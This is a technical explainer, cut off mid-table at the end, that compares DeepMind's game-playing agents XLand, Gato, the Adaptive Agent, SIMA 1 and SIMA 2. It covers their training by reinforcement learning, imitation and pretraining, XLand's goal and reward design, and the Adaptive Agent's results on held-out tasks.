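# Game agents between reinforcement learning from scratch and pretrained language models: XLand, the Adaptive Agent, Gato, SIMA and SIMA 2

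## What distinguishes the five agents

Between 2021 and 2025, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) published five agents that each perform many tasks in simulated worlds. An agent here is a program that repeatedly receives observations of its surroundings and returns actions. Earlier game-playing agents mostly learned one game with one fixed aim. These five receive a description or demonstration of the task as part of their input, so one network can handle many tasks.

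The oldest agent is known by the name of its environment, XLand, a generator of small 3D worlds and games that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Gato, from *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), uses a single network to play Atari games, caption images and move a robot arm. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team built the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, for an extended version of XLand and described it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The first SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent), called SIMA 1 here, follows short English instructions in commercial video games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) presented it. SIMA 2, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), is a version of Gemini, Google's family of models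 for text and images, trained further to operate a keyboard and mouse.

### Basic terms

One of the simplest XLand games is enough to explain most of the vocabulary. A single player receives reward whenever it is near a purple sphere. The player does best to stand still if the sphere starts beside it, but has to search if the sphere starts out of sight. If the sphere rolls away, the player has to intercept it or stop it with a gadget that freezes objects for five seconds.

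An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns everything observed so far into a probability for each possible action. In all five agents, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm changes the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In the sphere game, the reward r is 1 at each time step when the player is near the sphere and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward doesn't show the agent how to search for the sphere. An untrained network moves more or less at random, and if it never reaches the sphere, every reward is zero and the algorithm has no behaviour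 to reinforce.

*Imitation learning*, or behavioural cloning, needs no reward. Researchers record players who walk to the sphere, and the network learns to predict each recorded action. Training minimises the sum of −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g), where π is the policy, aₜ the recorded action, o₁ to oₜ the observations up to that moment and g the goal. Every recorded step supplies a training signal, so the agent doesn't have to find a first reward before it can learn. However, what the network learns depends on whoever made the recordings. On Atari, for example, Reed and colleagues found that the specialist agents that produced Gato's data still outperformed Gato. *Distillation* is a similar method in which one network learns to match the action probabilities of another.

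*Training from scratch* (also "tabula rasa") starts from random weights. The symbols for "purple", "sphere" and "near" are arbitrary inputs at first, and the network learns to use them only by training on the task. *Pretraining* is earlier training on large general datasets of text, images or video, and the agent starts from the resulting weights. A network that has already matched millions of captions to pictures begins the sphere game with some connection between the word "purple" and purple pixels. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training of a pretrained model on examples of the desired output. When those examples are recorded game actions, SFT amounts to behavioural cloning from a better starting point. A vision and language model trained this way to output actions is a *vision-language-action model*.

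A *goal-conditioned* agent receives its current goal as an input. If the goal changes from "near the purple sphere" to "not near the purple sphere", the agent should walk away from the sphere without any change to its weights. An agent without such an input would need retraining.

A *held-out* task is one that researchers keep out of training and use only for testing, but such tasks vary in how new they are to the agent. Researchers might place the purple sphere in an unfamiliar room, set a goal absent from training, or move the agent to a different game with its own menus and controls. The SIMA Team distinguishes held-out states, which are saved positions in games the agent has trained on, from held-out environments, where the visuals, menus and mechanics are all new. Pretraining makes it harder still to tell how new a task is. SIMA 2's training on gameplay left out Minecraft, but the team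 chose it as a test partly to see how far the agent could rely on information about the game already in Gemini.

A test is *zero-shot* if the agent gets no practice and no further training on the new task. AdA's second and third attempts at a task are therefore not zero-shot. Its weights stay fixed, but its memory carries over from one attempt to the next. Improvement through this memory is called *in-context adaptation*.

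### Why single-game agents broke

RL agents of the mid-2010s could reach high scores in a game and still fail when a detail of it changed. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) used A3C, then a leading RL algorithm, to train an agent on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. They then shifted the paddle upward by a few pixels and tested the agent without further training. It averaged 0.60 points per episode, with a standard deviation of about 20. A version that also received the positions of the paddle's parts and the shapes of the objects averaged 11.10. With a wall in the middle of the screen, the two versions scored 9.55 and 8.00 respectively. The paper's own system, which learns explicit rules of cause and effect and plans with them, scored 41.42 with the shifted paddle and 35.22 with the wall. The paper attributes A3C's low scores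 to its having learned which actions pay off on the standard screen, a mapping that no longer applied when the layout changed, and not that actions move the paddle and the paddle redirects the ball. The paper gives no A3C score for the unmodified game, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The SIMA Team cites this experiment as an example of brittle "from-scratch" agents and contrasts them with SIMA 2. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of having no pretraining from the effect of narrow training. The Breakout agent had no pretraining, but it had also seen only one version of one game, so nothing in its training penalised a policy tied to the exact position of the paddle. The XLand agent had no pretraining either, but it practised on about 700,000 different games and earned at least some reward in every held-out test task that humans could solve. Narrow training must therefore account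 for a good part of the brittleness.

### The agents side by side

| Agent | Year | Pretrained parts | Form of the goal | Role of imitation | Role of RL | Training worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agent | 2021 | None | Logical formula over relations such as *near*, *on*, *see* and *hold* | Each generation distils the best agent of the previous one | Main source of skill | Generated 3D worlds with up to three players |
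| Gato | 2022 | None; text and image data make up 14.7% of the training mix | Usually a demonstration of the task, as a prompt | The whole of training, mostly on recordings of specialist RL agents | None for Gato itself; RL produced the specialists | 604 tasks, including Atari, DeepMind Lab, BabyAI, Meta-World and a real robot arm |
| Adaptive Agent (AdA) | 2023 | None | Logical formula, as in XLand | Early distillation from a smaller agent that RL had trained from scratch | Main source of skill, including adaptation during a test | XLand 2.0, with hidden rules about how objects combine |
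| SIMA 1 | 2024 | Vision encoders only | Free-form English instruction | Main training method, on recordings of human play | None | Seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and four research environments |
| SIMA 2 | 2025 | The whole model (Gemini Flash-Lite) | Natural language, images or sketches | SFT on human play and on synthetic reasoning and dialogue | Follows SFT, on tasks with checkable outcomes | Seven commercial games and three research environments |

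The XLand agent and AdA had no language pretraining and received no English. Their goals are written in a synthetic language of logical relations. The sphere game is a single relation, *near(me, purple sphere)*, and longer goals join relations with "and", "or" and "not", such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it". The agent receives an encoding of this formula, and the simulator computes the reward from the same formula, so the reward always matches the stated goal. The vocabulary is tiny, with only three object colours and four shapes in the original XLand. When these agents succeed at unfamiliar goals, they are recombining familiar symbols, so their success doesn't show whether they could understand ordinary language.

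RL can teach an agent words, within limits. Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind had already shown this in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017). Their agent started with no knowledge of language. In each episode it stood in a 3D room with two objects, received a one-word instruction, and earned +1 for picking the right object or −1 for the wrong one. The 59 instruction words covered shape, colour, pattern, relative size and shade. With reward alone, the agent learned nothing after millions of episodes. It learned once the researchers added auxiliary objectives that provide a signal at every step, such as predicting the next image and predicting the instruction's words from the current view.

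The same agent could also combine words. It trained on single colour and shape words and about 90% of the possible colour-shape pairs, and was then tested on the remaining pairs without updating its weights. It chose the correct object well above chance, even though both objects in each test matched held-out pairs, which prevented it from finding the answer by ruling out a familiar one. It also applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, but was less reliable with "lighter" and "darker" on new colours. These results show that an agent can ground words in a 3D world without pretraining. But the vocabulary was small, the instructions followed templates such as "pick the X", and the agent could use only words that had occurred in training.

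Gato and SIMA 1 learned by imitation, not RL. Most of the recordings Gato learned from came from RL agents, but Gato itself never acted for reward during training. Reed and colleagues trained it "offline in a purely supervised manner", and note that nothing in principle prevents adding RL. The way Gato is given its goals is also unusual. By default, the researchers prompt it with a successful demonstration of the task before it acts. Some of its worlds, such as BabyAI, also supply text instructions.

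People made the recordings used for SIMA 1. Abi Raad and colleagues write that large-scale RL is hard in commercial games because each running copy needs a graphics processor, which rules out the hundreds or thousands of parallel copies that RL experiments often use. The games also give the agent no access to rewards, and they register no event that corresponds to an instruction such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot".

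These papers use the word "pretrained" in different senses. Reed and colleagues apply it to Gato's main training run, which trained one network on text, images and control data together. The Adaptive Agents Team describes a teacher "pre-trained from scratch via RL", meaning a smaller agent that learned in XLand before AdA did. Neither Gato nor the teacher started with weights from an earlier general-purpose model.

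SIMA 1 began with pretrained weights only for vision. It used SPARC, a model that learned to align images with text in fine detail, and Phenaki, a video prediction model, and the researchers trained both further on game data. The SIMA Team states in *SIMA 2* that the earlier agent's language encoding was learned from scratch. This limited the agent to the vocabulary of its annotated gameplay. Some knowledge derived from text may still have reached it through SPARC, since captions shaped that model's image features, so "no pretrained language" slightly overstates the case.

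The five agents cannot be ordered by how much pretraining they use. AdA came after Gato but used no general text or images. Gato learned from general text and SIMA 1 did not, but of the two, only SIMA 1 started from pretrained weights. The source of the training signal also differs. It was programmed rewards for XLand and AdA, recordings of other agents for Gato, recordings of people for SIMA 1, and human recordings followed by rewards for SIMA 2.

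SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 are the most similar pair, because they share most of their games and the same keyboard-and-mouse interface. In its training worlds, SIMA 2 succeeds on average about twice as often as SIMA 1. This improvement is the combined effect of several changes. The SIMA Team replaced separate vision and language components with one Gemini model, added synthetic examples of reasoning and dialogue, introduced RL and changed the set of games. Measuring how much pretrained language contributed would require an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component, keeps the rest unchanged and measures how much performance drops.

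## XLand: reinforcement learning from scratch on generated games

The XLand agent of Stooke and colleagues learned all of its skills through RL in generated worlds, so it is a useful baseline for the later agents that started from human play or a language model.

### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player, and policies for the *co-players*, the other players in the world. For the player in training, a task is

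x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ)),

where w is the world, gᵢ is the goal of player i, and π₂ to πₙ are the co-players' policies. All three parts affect what the player should do. Suppose two players both want to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. In an open room, the player does best to walk to the nearer sphere. If the co-player takes the purple sphere and runs off, the player should go for the yellow one. If the co-player has a tagging gadget, which removes its target for three seconds and returns it to its starting point, the player may need to stay out of sight.

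The world is the state at the start of an episode: the layout of the floor, the positions of objects and players, and each player's gadget. A program fills a grid with ramps and floor tiles of different heights, following rules that keep the tiles connected. A grid of nine by nine tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. To obtain worlds that are hard to navigate, the researchers trained a separate agent to find one object and repeatedly mutated the worlds it practised in. They kept a mutated world only if the agent succeeded in at least 1 but fewer than 50 of 100 attempts. As the agent improved, the worlds they kept had longer paths, more forks and better-hidden objects.

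Goals use four relations. *Near* means within one metre, *on* means touching a floor of a given colour, *hold* means carrying an object, and *see* means having something in view. The relations apply to nine kinds of object, five floor colours, and the players "me" and "opponent". This gives 212 basic statements, such as *near(black cube, purple sphere)*. Each statement φ has the value 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, and a goal may also include its negation. A goal is an OR of ANDs:

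g = (φ₁₁ ∧ φ₁₂ ∧ …) ∨ (φ₂₁ ∧ φ₂₂ ∧ …) ∨ …

Each bracket is an *option*, a set of conditions that must all hold at once. With three options of three conditions each, the language can express more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

The simulator computes the reward in state s as

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s).

The minimum is 1 only if every condition in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. Take the goal "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". Six moments from an episode might look like this:

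| Moment | What happens | Holds purple sphere | Near yellow sphere | Sees opponent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The player starts with nothing in hand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | It picks up the purple sphere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The opponent walks into view | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | The opponent leaves and the player reaches the yellow sphere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | The opponent comes back into view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
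| 6 | The player drops the purple sphere and the opponent leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At moment 2 the player has met half of the first option and earns nothing. At moment 5 it has met both options but earns only 1. The simulator repeats this calculation at all 900 steps of an episode, so no player can score more than 900. The best policy for this goal may be to find the opponent and keep looking at it, unless the opponent's goal is to hide.

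At each step the agent receives a small colour image from its own viewpoint, readings about any object it is holding, its previous action, and its goal. DeepMind's 2021 announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, describes the goal input as text, but the network receives numerical codes for the relations and their arguments. The agent can't see its co-players' goals. It also can't see its reward, which only the training algorithm uses, so at moment 3 it has to work out from the image that its goal is now satisfied.

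### The training system

The agent's network first combines the current image with a memory of earlier observations, without using the goal. A side branch learns to predict which of the goal's conditions are currently true. A *goal attention* module (GOAT) then uses the encoded goal to pick out the relevant parts of the memory. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option, each time estimating the agent's expected future reward.

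The design relies on a simple inequality. If V*(g) is the reward an ideal player would collect under goal g, and ĝᵢ is one option taken alone, then

V*(g) ≥ maxᵢ V*(ĝᵢ),

because the player can always ignore the other options. Suppose the network estimates 400 for "see the opponent" alone but 300 for the whole goal above. The estimates are inconsistent, so the module moves the agent's internal state towards the one for "see the opponent", and training raises the estimate for the whole goal. In one recorded episode, an agent was about to carry a black pyramid to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there instead.

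Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. *Dynamic task generation* filters them. For each proposed task, the agent and a control policy that acts at random play ten episodes each. The task enters training only if it passes three tests:

1. The agent rarely scores high: Pr[R > mₛ] < m_solved.
2. The agent usually beats the control policy by a margin: Pr[R > R_control + m_margin] > m_better.
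3. The control policy's average score is below a limit, m_control.

R is the agent's total reward in an episode, and the m's are adjustable thresholds. Stooke and colleagues give example values of 450 for a high score, 2 for the margin, and 5 for the control policy's limit. With strict settings, a single episode above 450 would rule a task out as too easy, and a single episode without a clear lead over random play would rule it out as too hard. The filter therefore selects tasks on which the agent has some success but can still improve.

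The best thresholds change as the agent learns, so the researchers used *population-based training* to adjust them. Several agents train in parallel with different thresholds and learning rates, and the system periodically compares them on separate validation tasks. When one agent is clearly better than another, the system copies the better agent's weights, training tasks and settings to the weaker one, then randomly alters some of the copied settings.

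Agents are hard to compare across games because 50 points may be excellent in one game and poor in another. The researchers therefore divided an agent's score in each game by a reference score, the best result that a mixture of known agents could guarantee against the available co-players. They sorted these normalised scores from worst to best and compared agents at several percentiles up to the median. Suppose one agent scores 100% in four games out of ten and nothing in the rest, while another scores 30% in all ten. The first has the higher average, 40% against 30%, but its median and every lower percentile are zero, so this measure ranks the second agent higher. The researchers chose it because they wanted an agent that rarely failed completely and was competent across many games, rather than one that excelled at a few.

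The process ran for five generations. In the first two, the agents trained with *self reward-play*, which replaces the normal reward with |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|. An agent whose goal is to be near a purple sphere is rewarded when it gets there, then has to leave to be rewarded again. This encourages it to keep changing its surroundings, both to meet its goal and to undo it. Under the normal reward, an agent that is already scoring risks losing reward whenever it moves. From the third generation on, the agents trained on the normal reward.

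After the first generation, each new agent spent its first four billion steps combining RL with distillation from a teacher, the best agent of the previous generation. The researchers switched distillation off whenever the new agent had just received reward, so distillation mainly taught it the teacher's ways of reaching a rewarding state. The teacher also joined the pool of co-players, which gave each generation stronger opponents.

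### Results on held-out tasks

According to DeepMind, the roughly 700,000 training games took place in 4,000 worlds and made up 3.4 million tasks. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, or about 850 years of play at normal speed. The main test set paired 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven co-players each, for 11,746 tasks. The researchers rejected any training game that was identical to a test game or differed from one only in the colours of the objects.

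| Measure on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward ("participation") | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

Self reward-play had already taught the agents to reach a rewarding state in most games. Later generations mainly learned to collect more reward, especially in the games where they were weakest.

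The median of 112% is relative to reference scores from a fixed set of agents. The set included agents from earlier in the project, some of them trained on simpler versions of XLand, as well as one that never moved and one that acted at random. A score above 100% means that the final agent did better than this group could guarantee, not that it played close to perfectly.

Participation is also easy to achieve, since a task counts if the agent is rewarded on just one of 900 steps. Stooke and colleagues examined the 5% of tasks with no reward and concluded that no human could solve them either. The claim that the agent scores in every task a human could solve is based on that conclusion. Most of the unrewarded tasks required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a certain floor, and in one task a physics bug had put the object out of reach. The conclusion is plausible, but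 Stooke and colleagues classified these tasks after seeing the agent fail them, and they report no human scores on the test set.

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of familiar games such as Hide and Seek. The final agent averaged 585 points per episode on this set. No score can exceed 900, so this is at least 65% of the best possible score. In Hide and Seek, the seeker's goal is *see(me, opponent)* and the hider's is *not(see(opponent, me))*. The fourth-generation agent moved about erratically when hiding, and when seeking it found the opponent and then stood still. The fifth-generation agent moved away from the seeker when hiding, often up a ramp to the far side of a platform, and followed the opponent closely when seeking. The researchers saved 13 versions of the agent during the fifth generation and played every pairing in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were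 better in both roles, although none had trained on Hide and Seek. Their training had included games in which the agent had to see an opponent who was pursuing some other goal.

In Capture the Flag, a player scores while its own cube and the opponent's cube are both on its home floor. Agents from the last two generations could reach the opponent's cube, but the earlier one often got lost on the way back or was tagged, while the final agent usually brought the cube home. In a variant of rock, paper, scissors, each coloured sphere counters another, and the opponent always tries to hold the yellow one. The final agent successfully stole the yellow sphere and kept it, but neither generation deliberately looked for the purple sphere, which beats yellow under the rules. The final agent seems to have applied a widely useful habit, taking whatever the opponent wants, without making full use of the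 rules in its goal.

The agent behaved similarly in other episodes. In one, it had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow ones apart. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute until they met the conditions, then left them alone. In another, it had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp, a situation the training generator couldn't produce. It threw objects until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind calls such episodes "glimpses of tool use" and acknowledges that the behaviour often looks accidental. The agent also earned no reward on a climbing task with a very similar description in the published list of hand-written tasks, so its ramp-building was probably unreliable.

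That climbing task was one of six hand-written tasks in which the agent never scored. In three others, it had to influence another player. Two of these involved a co-player that follows the agent, which had to lead it to a particular floor. In the third, the agent had to make a player stand near certain objects. The agent can't see the co-player's goal, so it needed to test how the co-player reacts, but it didn't. In the fifth task, it could see a cube but had to take an indirect route to reach it. In the sixth, it had to bridge a wide gap. Stooke and colleagues report that in such tasks the agent walked into the chasm and stayed trapped. Its training worlds had no inescapable areas, so it had never had a reason to avoid them.

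### What each part of the training contributed

The researchers tested the training system by removing parts of it. Agents trained from random weights with dynamic task generation and self reward-play reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing either part lowered participation substantially. Without both, and without the related change to how the algorithm discounts future reward, agents learned nothing useful from a broad set of random tasks, even after billions of steps.

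A second set of experiments copied the conditions of the third generation and ran for 20 billion steps. The researchers compared normalised scores at the 10th percentile, which reflect performance on the harder games:

| Change to the full system | Effect on the 10th-percentile score |
|---|---|
| Replace population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings | About 20% lower |
| Also replace the goal-attention network with a simpler one | About another 30% lower |
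| Remove dynamic task generation and keep the other parts | About 65% lower |

Task selection had the largest effect. The effect of the goal-attention network was measured in a system without population-based training, so it may differ in the full system. The reported spread is between agents within each population, not between repeated runs, so the smaller effects are less certain.

The fourth generation also kept training alongside the fifth, to test whether starting a new generation was worthwhile. The fifth did better after the same amount of additional training. This supports starting a new generation but doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the fifth generation also had the best fourth-generation agent as an extra opponent.

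### Fine-tuning on a single task

The final agent could also serve as a starting point for learning one task well. The researchers trained it further on individual hand-written tasks for 100 million steps, about 30 minutes on their hardware, without task generation or population-based training. They also trained a network with random initial weights for the same number of steps.

| Agent | Average score, as a share of the 900-point maximum |
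|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| Final XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Final XLand agent after 100 million further steps | 77% |

The network trained from scratch earned no reward on most of these tasks. The fine-tuned agent improved on every one and learned the easier of the two leading tasks that it had failed zero-shot. Stooke and colleagues report an average improvement of 340%. This is much more than the rise from 39% to 77%, presumably because they averaged the gains on individual tasks, some of which started from very low scores.

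The comparison shows that practice on many XLand games makes another XLand task faster to learn. It doesn't rule out that RL from scratch could solve these tasks with more training, because the fine-tuned agent had already trained for about 2,000 times as many steps as the agent that started from scratch. The general training saves steps overall when it can be reused for many later tasks.

### How general the agent is

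Stooke and colleagues use "generally capable" in their paper's title but do not define it strictly. They describe it through the aims behind their percentile measure. By that standard, the test results support calling the agents generally capable within XLand.

Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner were more cautious in *Proposal*, putting "generally capable" in quotation marks and describing the agents as behaving "somewhat competently" in an environment with generated maps and tasks. They had good reason to be cautious, because although the test games were new, the agent had met the same objects, relations, floor tiles, gadgets, controls and physics throughout training. The figure of 10³⁷ games also overstates the variety, because many of them require the same behaviour. Putting a black cube near a purple sphere takes the same skills as putting a yellow cube near a black sphere. A much smaller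 set of skills, such as searching, carrying, blocking, tagging and following, covers a large share of the games.

Even so, the agent can't have got through the tests by memorisation. It had practised on a tiny fraction of the possible games, and the check for recoloured copies removed the easiest matches. It had to combine familiar conditions in new ways, in new layouts and against mostly unfamiliar co-players. Its occasional success in a world without ramps is stronger evidence, because the training generator could not have created that world.

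The agent coped well when a test rearranged things it knew, but did badly when a test broke a regularity that had held throughout training, such as the absence of inescapable pits, or when it had to discover how another player would respond. Stooke and colleagues didn't test the agent in another simulator, with new kinds of object or with different physical rules, and they fine-tuned it only in XLand, so their results don't show how much of its skill would transfer elsewhere.

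DeepMind's announcement makes the narrower claim that the agents "are starting to be generally capable within this task space", which fits the evidence better than the paper's title does. In response to the remaining uncertainty, Meulemans and colleagues proposed experiments to measure how an RL agent's generalisation depends on the complexity of its tasks, and DeepMind trained its next agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, in a version of XLand whose rules also changed from task to task.

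## The Adaptive Agent: learning to adapt within an episode

The rules of the XLand agent's world were fixed, so it could learn them once, in training. The Adaptive Agent (AdA) practised on tasks whose rules differ and are often hidden, so it can solve them reliably only by experimenting and remembering what happened. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes how DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained it to do this from scratch.

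### Learning without changing the weights

Ordinary RL learns slowly, through many small changes to the weights. *Meta-reinforcement learning* (meta-RL) uses this slow process to train a network that can learn a new task quickly. In AdA, this quick learning is in-context adaptation. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) calls such methods *in-context reinforcement learning*.

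The method depends on dividing the agent's experience into trials and episodes. A *trial* is one attempt at a task and lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 time steps. An *episode* is a series of k trials of the same task. After each trial, the simulator resets the world to its starting state, except for the direction the agent faces. The agent's memory carries over between trials and is cleared only when a new episode begins. During training, k varied from 1 to 6.

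If each trial has T steps, training maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵏᵀ⁻¹r₍ₖᵀ₋₁₎,

with γ set to 0.99. The sum runs straight through the boundaries between trials. Suppose the agent picks up an unfamiliar object in trial 1, this reveals a rule, and the agent uses the rule to earn reward in trial 2. Training then reinforces both the picking up and the use of the memory. The agent also needs to know whether an experiment worked, so AdA, unlike the XLand agent, receives its previous reward as an input.

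A task called 3 Spheres Jumbled shows how memory helps an agent improve across trials. Holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, but a trial lasts 10 seconds, long enough to reach only one. An agent without memory can only guess, so it succeeds in a third of its trials. An ideal agent with memory also succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first trial. In the second, it repeats its first guess if that was correct and otherwise tries one of the other two spheres, so its probability of success is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. By the third trial it always succeeds.

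### XLand 2.0 and its hidden rules

The team extended XLand with *production rules*, which make objects turn into other objects. A rule has a condition and a list of objects that appear when the condition holds. For example,

near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, black cube

means that when a yellow sphere comes within a metre of a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube and a new black cube take their place. The list may be empty, in which case the objects simply vanish.

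AdA receives an encoded description of the rules, but the task can hide parts of it. Take the rule touching(black pyramid, purple sphere) → black cube:

| What the task hides | What AdA receives |
|---|---|
| The whole rule | Only the fact that a rule exists |
| An object | touching(?1, purple sphere) → black cube |
| The relation | ?1(black pyramid, purple sphere) → black cube |

Hidden objects and relations carry numbers, so the agent can tell when the same unknown object occurs in two rules.

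To build a single-player task, a program first picks a goal, which in XLand 2.0 is one relation or its negation. It then adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to obtain the objects in the goal, along with up to ten distractor objects that play no part in the chain. It also adds dead-end rules, some of which use up objects the player needs and can leave the task unsolvable until the next trial, so an agent that triggers every rule it can find will often fail. The team estimates that the program can generate at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

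### Wrong Pair Disappears

The team wrote a set of *probe tasks* by hand to test particular kinds of adaptation. In Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right two objects touch, and another destroys two objects when the wrong pair touch. The terrain limits visibility and has drops that the player can't climb back up.

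The 2023 conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* shows an episode with three trials of 20 seconds each:

| Trial | Earlier experience of the task | What AdA did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Explored and reached the dead end | 0 |
| 2 | 20 seconds | Found a combination that produced the cube | 13 |
| 3 | 40 seconds | Solved the task again by a more rewarding route | 16 |

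The dead end in trial 1 cost AdA all its reward for that trial, but it also supplied information. An easier version of the task shows how much a player can learn from one failure. It reveals both rules except for the objects in their conditions:

touching(?1, ?2) → black cube
touching(?3, ?2) → nothing

If two objects vanish when they touch, they must be ?3 and ?2. The productive pair contains ?2, so the player should next combine one of those two objects with something else. In the fully hidden version, the player must also discover what form the rules take. With eight trials, AdA's score in the last trial was nearly as high as that of a copy the team had trained further on the probe tasks.

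The team describes the early trials as "hypothesis-driven exploration". This is an interpretation of the agent's paths, based on recordings and scores rather than a direct look at what the network represented. The scores do show that AdA used its experience. Four other probe tasks, named Same Signature, show this especially clearly because they look identical at the first step, with the same world, objects, goal and number of fully hidden rules. In one, two objects of matching colour produce the goal object. Another requires three rules in sequence, and a third has two dead ends. In the fourth, the player must destroy a black sphere before making a yellow cube, because otherwise both vanish when they come into each other's line of sight. No fixed sequence of actions works for all four, so an agent must adjust to what happens during the test.

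### Memory and the learning algorithm

AdA receives the same kinds of input as the XLand agent, plus the visible parts of the rules, the time left and its previous reward. Its network turns the inputs from each step into a single list of numbers. These lists pass into a Transformer-XL, a version of the Transformer network used in most large language models. The Transformer's central operation, *attention*, compares the present step with stored information about earlier steps and draws on whichever are relevant. Transformer-XL stores the results of earlier calculations at every layer, and AdA normally keeps 300 steps in each of its six layers. Because the stored results themselves draw on earlier steps, the agent can in principle use information from up to 300 × 6 = 1,800 steps back.

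The team compared three types of memory in networks of equal total size, each trained for 50 billion steps. A standard recurrent network, which compresses the past into one running summary, failed to adapt. Adding attention over stored summaries made up most of the difference between it and Transformer-XL, which performed best.

The training algorithm is Muesli, which DeepMind researchers had published in 2021. Muesli adds a small predictive model to the Transformer's output. For the current step and the next four, the model predicts the reward, the total future reward, and the probability of each action. Training reduces the squared error of the two reward predictions and moves the predicted action probabilities towards an improved policy,

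π_target(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(clip(A(a))),

where A(a), the *advantage*, estimates how much better action a is than the policy's average choice. Clipping limits how far one estimate can shift the policy. If two actions each have a probability of 0.5 and clipped advantages of +1 and −1, the target probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Muesli is a general RL algorithm and contains no special procedure for trying out rules. AdA's exploration comes from applying it to episodes in which exploration pays.

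### Choosing tasks and starting from a smaller agent

As in the original XLand, random tasks needed filtering, and the team tried two ways to do it.

*No-op filtering* adapts XLand's dynamic task generation, using a control policy that does nothing instead of one that acts at random. It rejects a task if AdA's score is at least 40% of the trial's duration in more than five of ten runs, or if its scores hardly vary. AdA must also perform either better or worse than the inactive policy. This allows tasks that begin solved and in which careless movement loses reward. One such probe task, Don't Act, gives reward from the start until the player touches or lifts an object.

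*Prioritised level replay* (PLR) keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks and trains AdA only on tasks drawn from it. It repeatedly evaluates new tasks, and a new task replaces the lowest-ranked one in the archive if it ranks higher. The ranking uses the agent's prediction error,

|rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − vₜ|,

where vₜ is the future reward that the agent predicts at step t. Suppose AdA predicts 8, receives 1, and then predicts 12. The error is |1 + 0.99 × 12 − 8| = 4.88, a sign that it has more to learn about this task. PLR averages the errors over the last trial of an episode and ignores the earlier trials. Surprises are normal while an agent is exploring, but large errors in the last trial suggest that it still hasn't mastered the task. The average is then normalised so that episodes with few trials don't dominate the archive.

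No-op filtering and PLR both greatly outperformed random task selection, and PLR did better than no-op filtering, especially with many trials. The tasks they selected became more complex as training went on, although neither method measures complexity.

AdA started its training with distillation from a smaller agent. The team first trained this teacher, which had 23 million parameters in its Transformer, for 25 billion steps. As in XLand, training then combined RL with distillation, for AdA's first four billion steps. The teacher took a week to train and AdA took another four weeks, on 64 of Google's TPU processors.

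This early distillation made large networks trainable. On two-player tasks, a network with 265 million Transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when both started from random weights. With distillation from the 23-million-parameter teacher, the larger network clearly overtook the smaller one. A student of the same size as its teacher also did far better than the teacher would have with the same total amount of experience, so the teacher's knowledge is not the whole explanation. The team suspects that networks form poor internal representations early in RL and that a student avoids them by starting with a competent teacher. A further round of distillation helped less than the first.

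### Results on held-out tasks

The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator as the training tasks, but with floor layouts and combinations of goal and production rules not used in training. The tested agent had 169 million Transformer parameters and had trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play at normal speed.

The team gave AdA between 1 and 13 trials and counted only the reward from the last one. They divided that reward by the best last-trial reward of a copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 means AdA matched an agent that had practised the tasks extensively.

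| Measure on the 1,000 test tasks | 1 trial | 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score at the 20th percentile | 0.04 | 0.61 |

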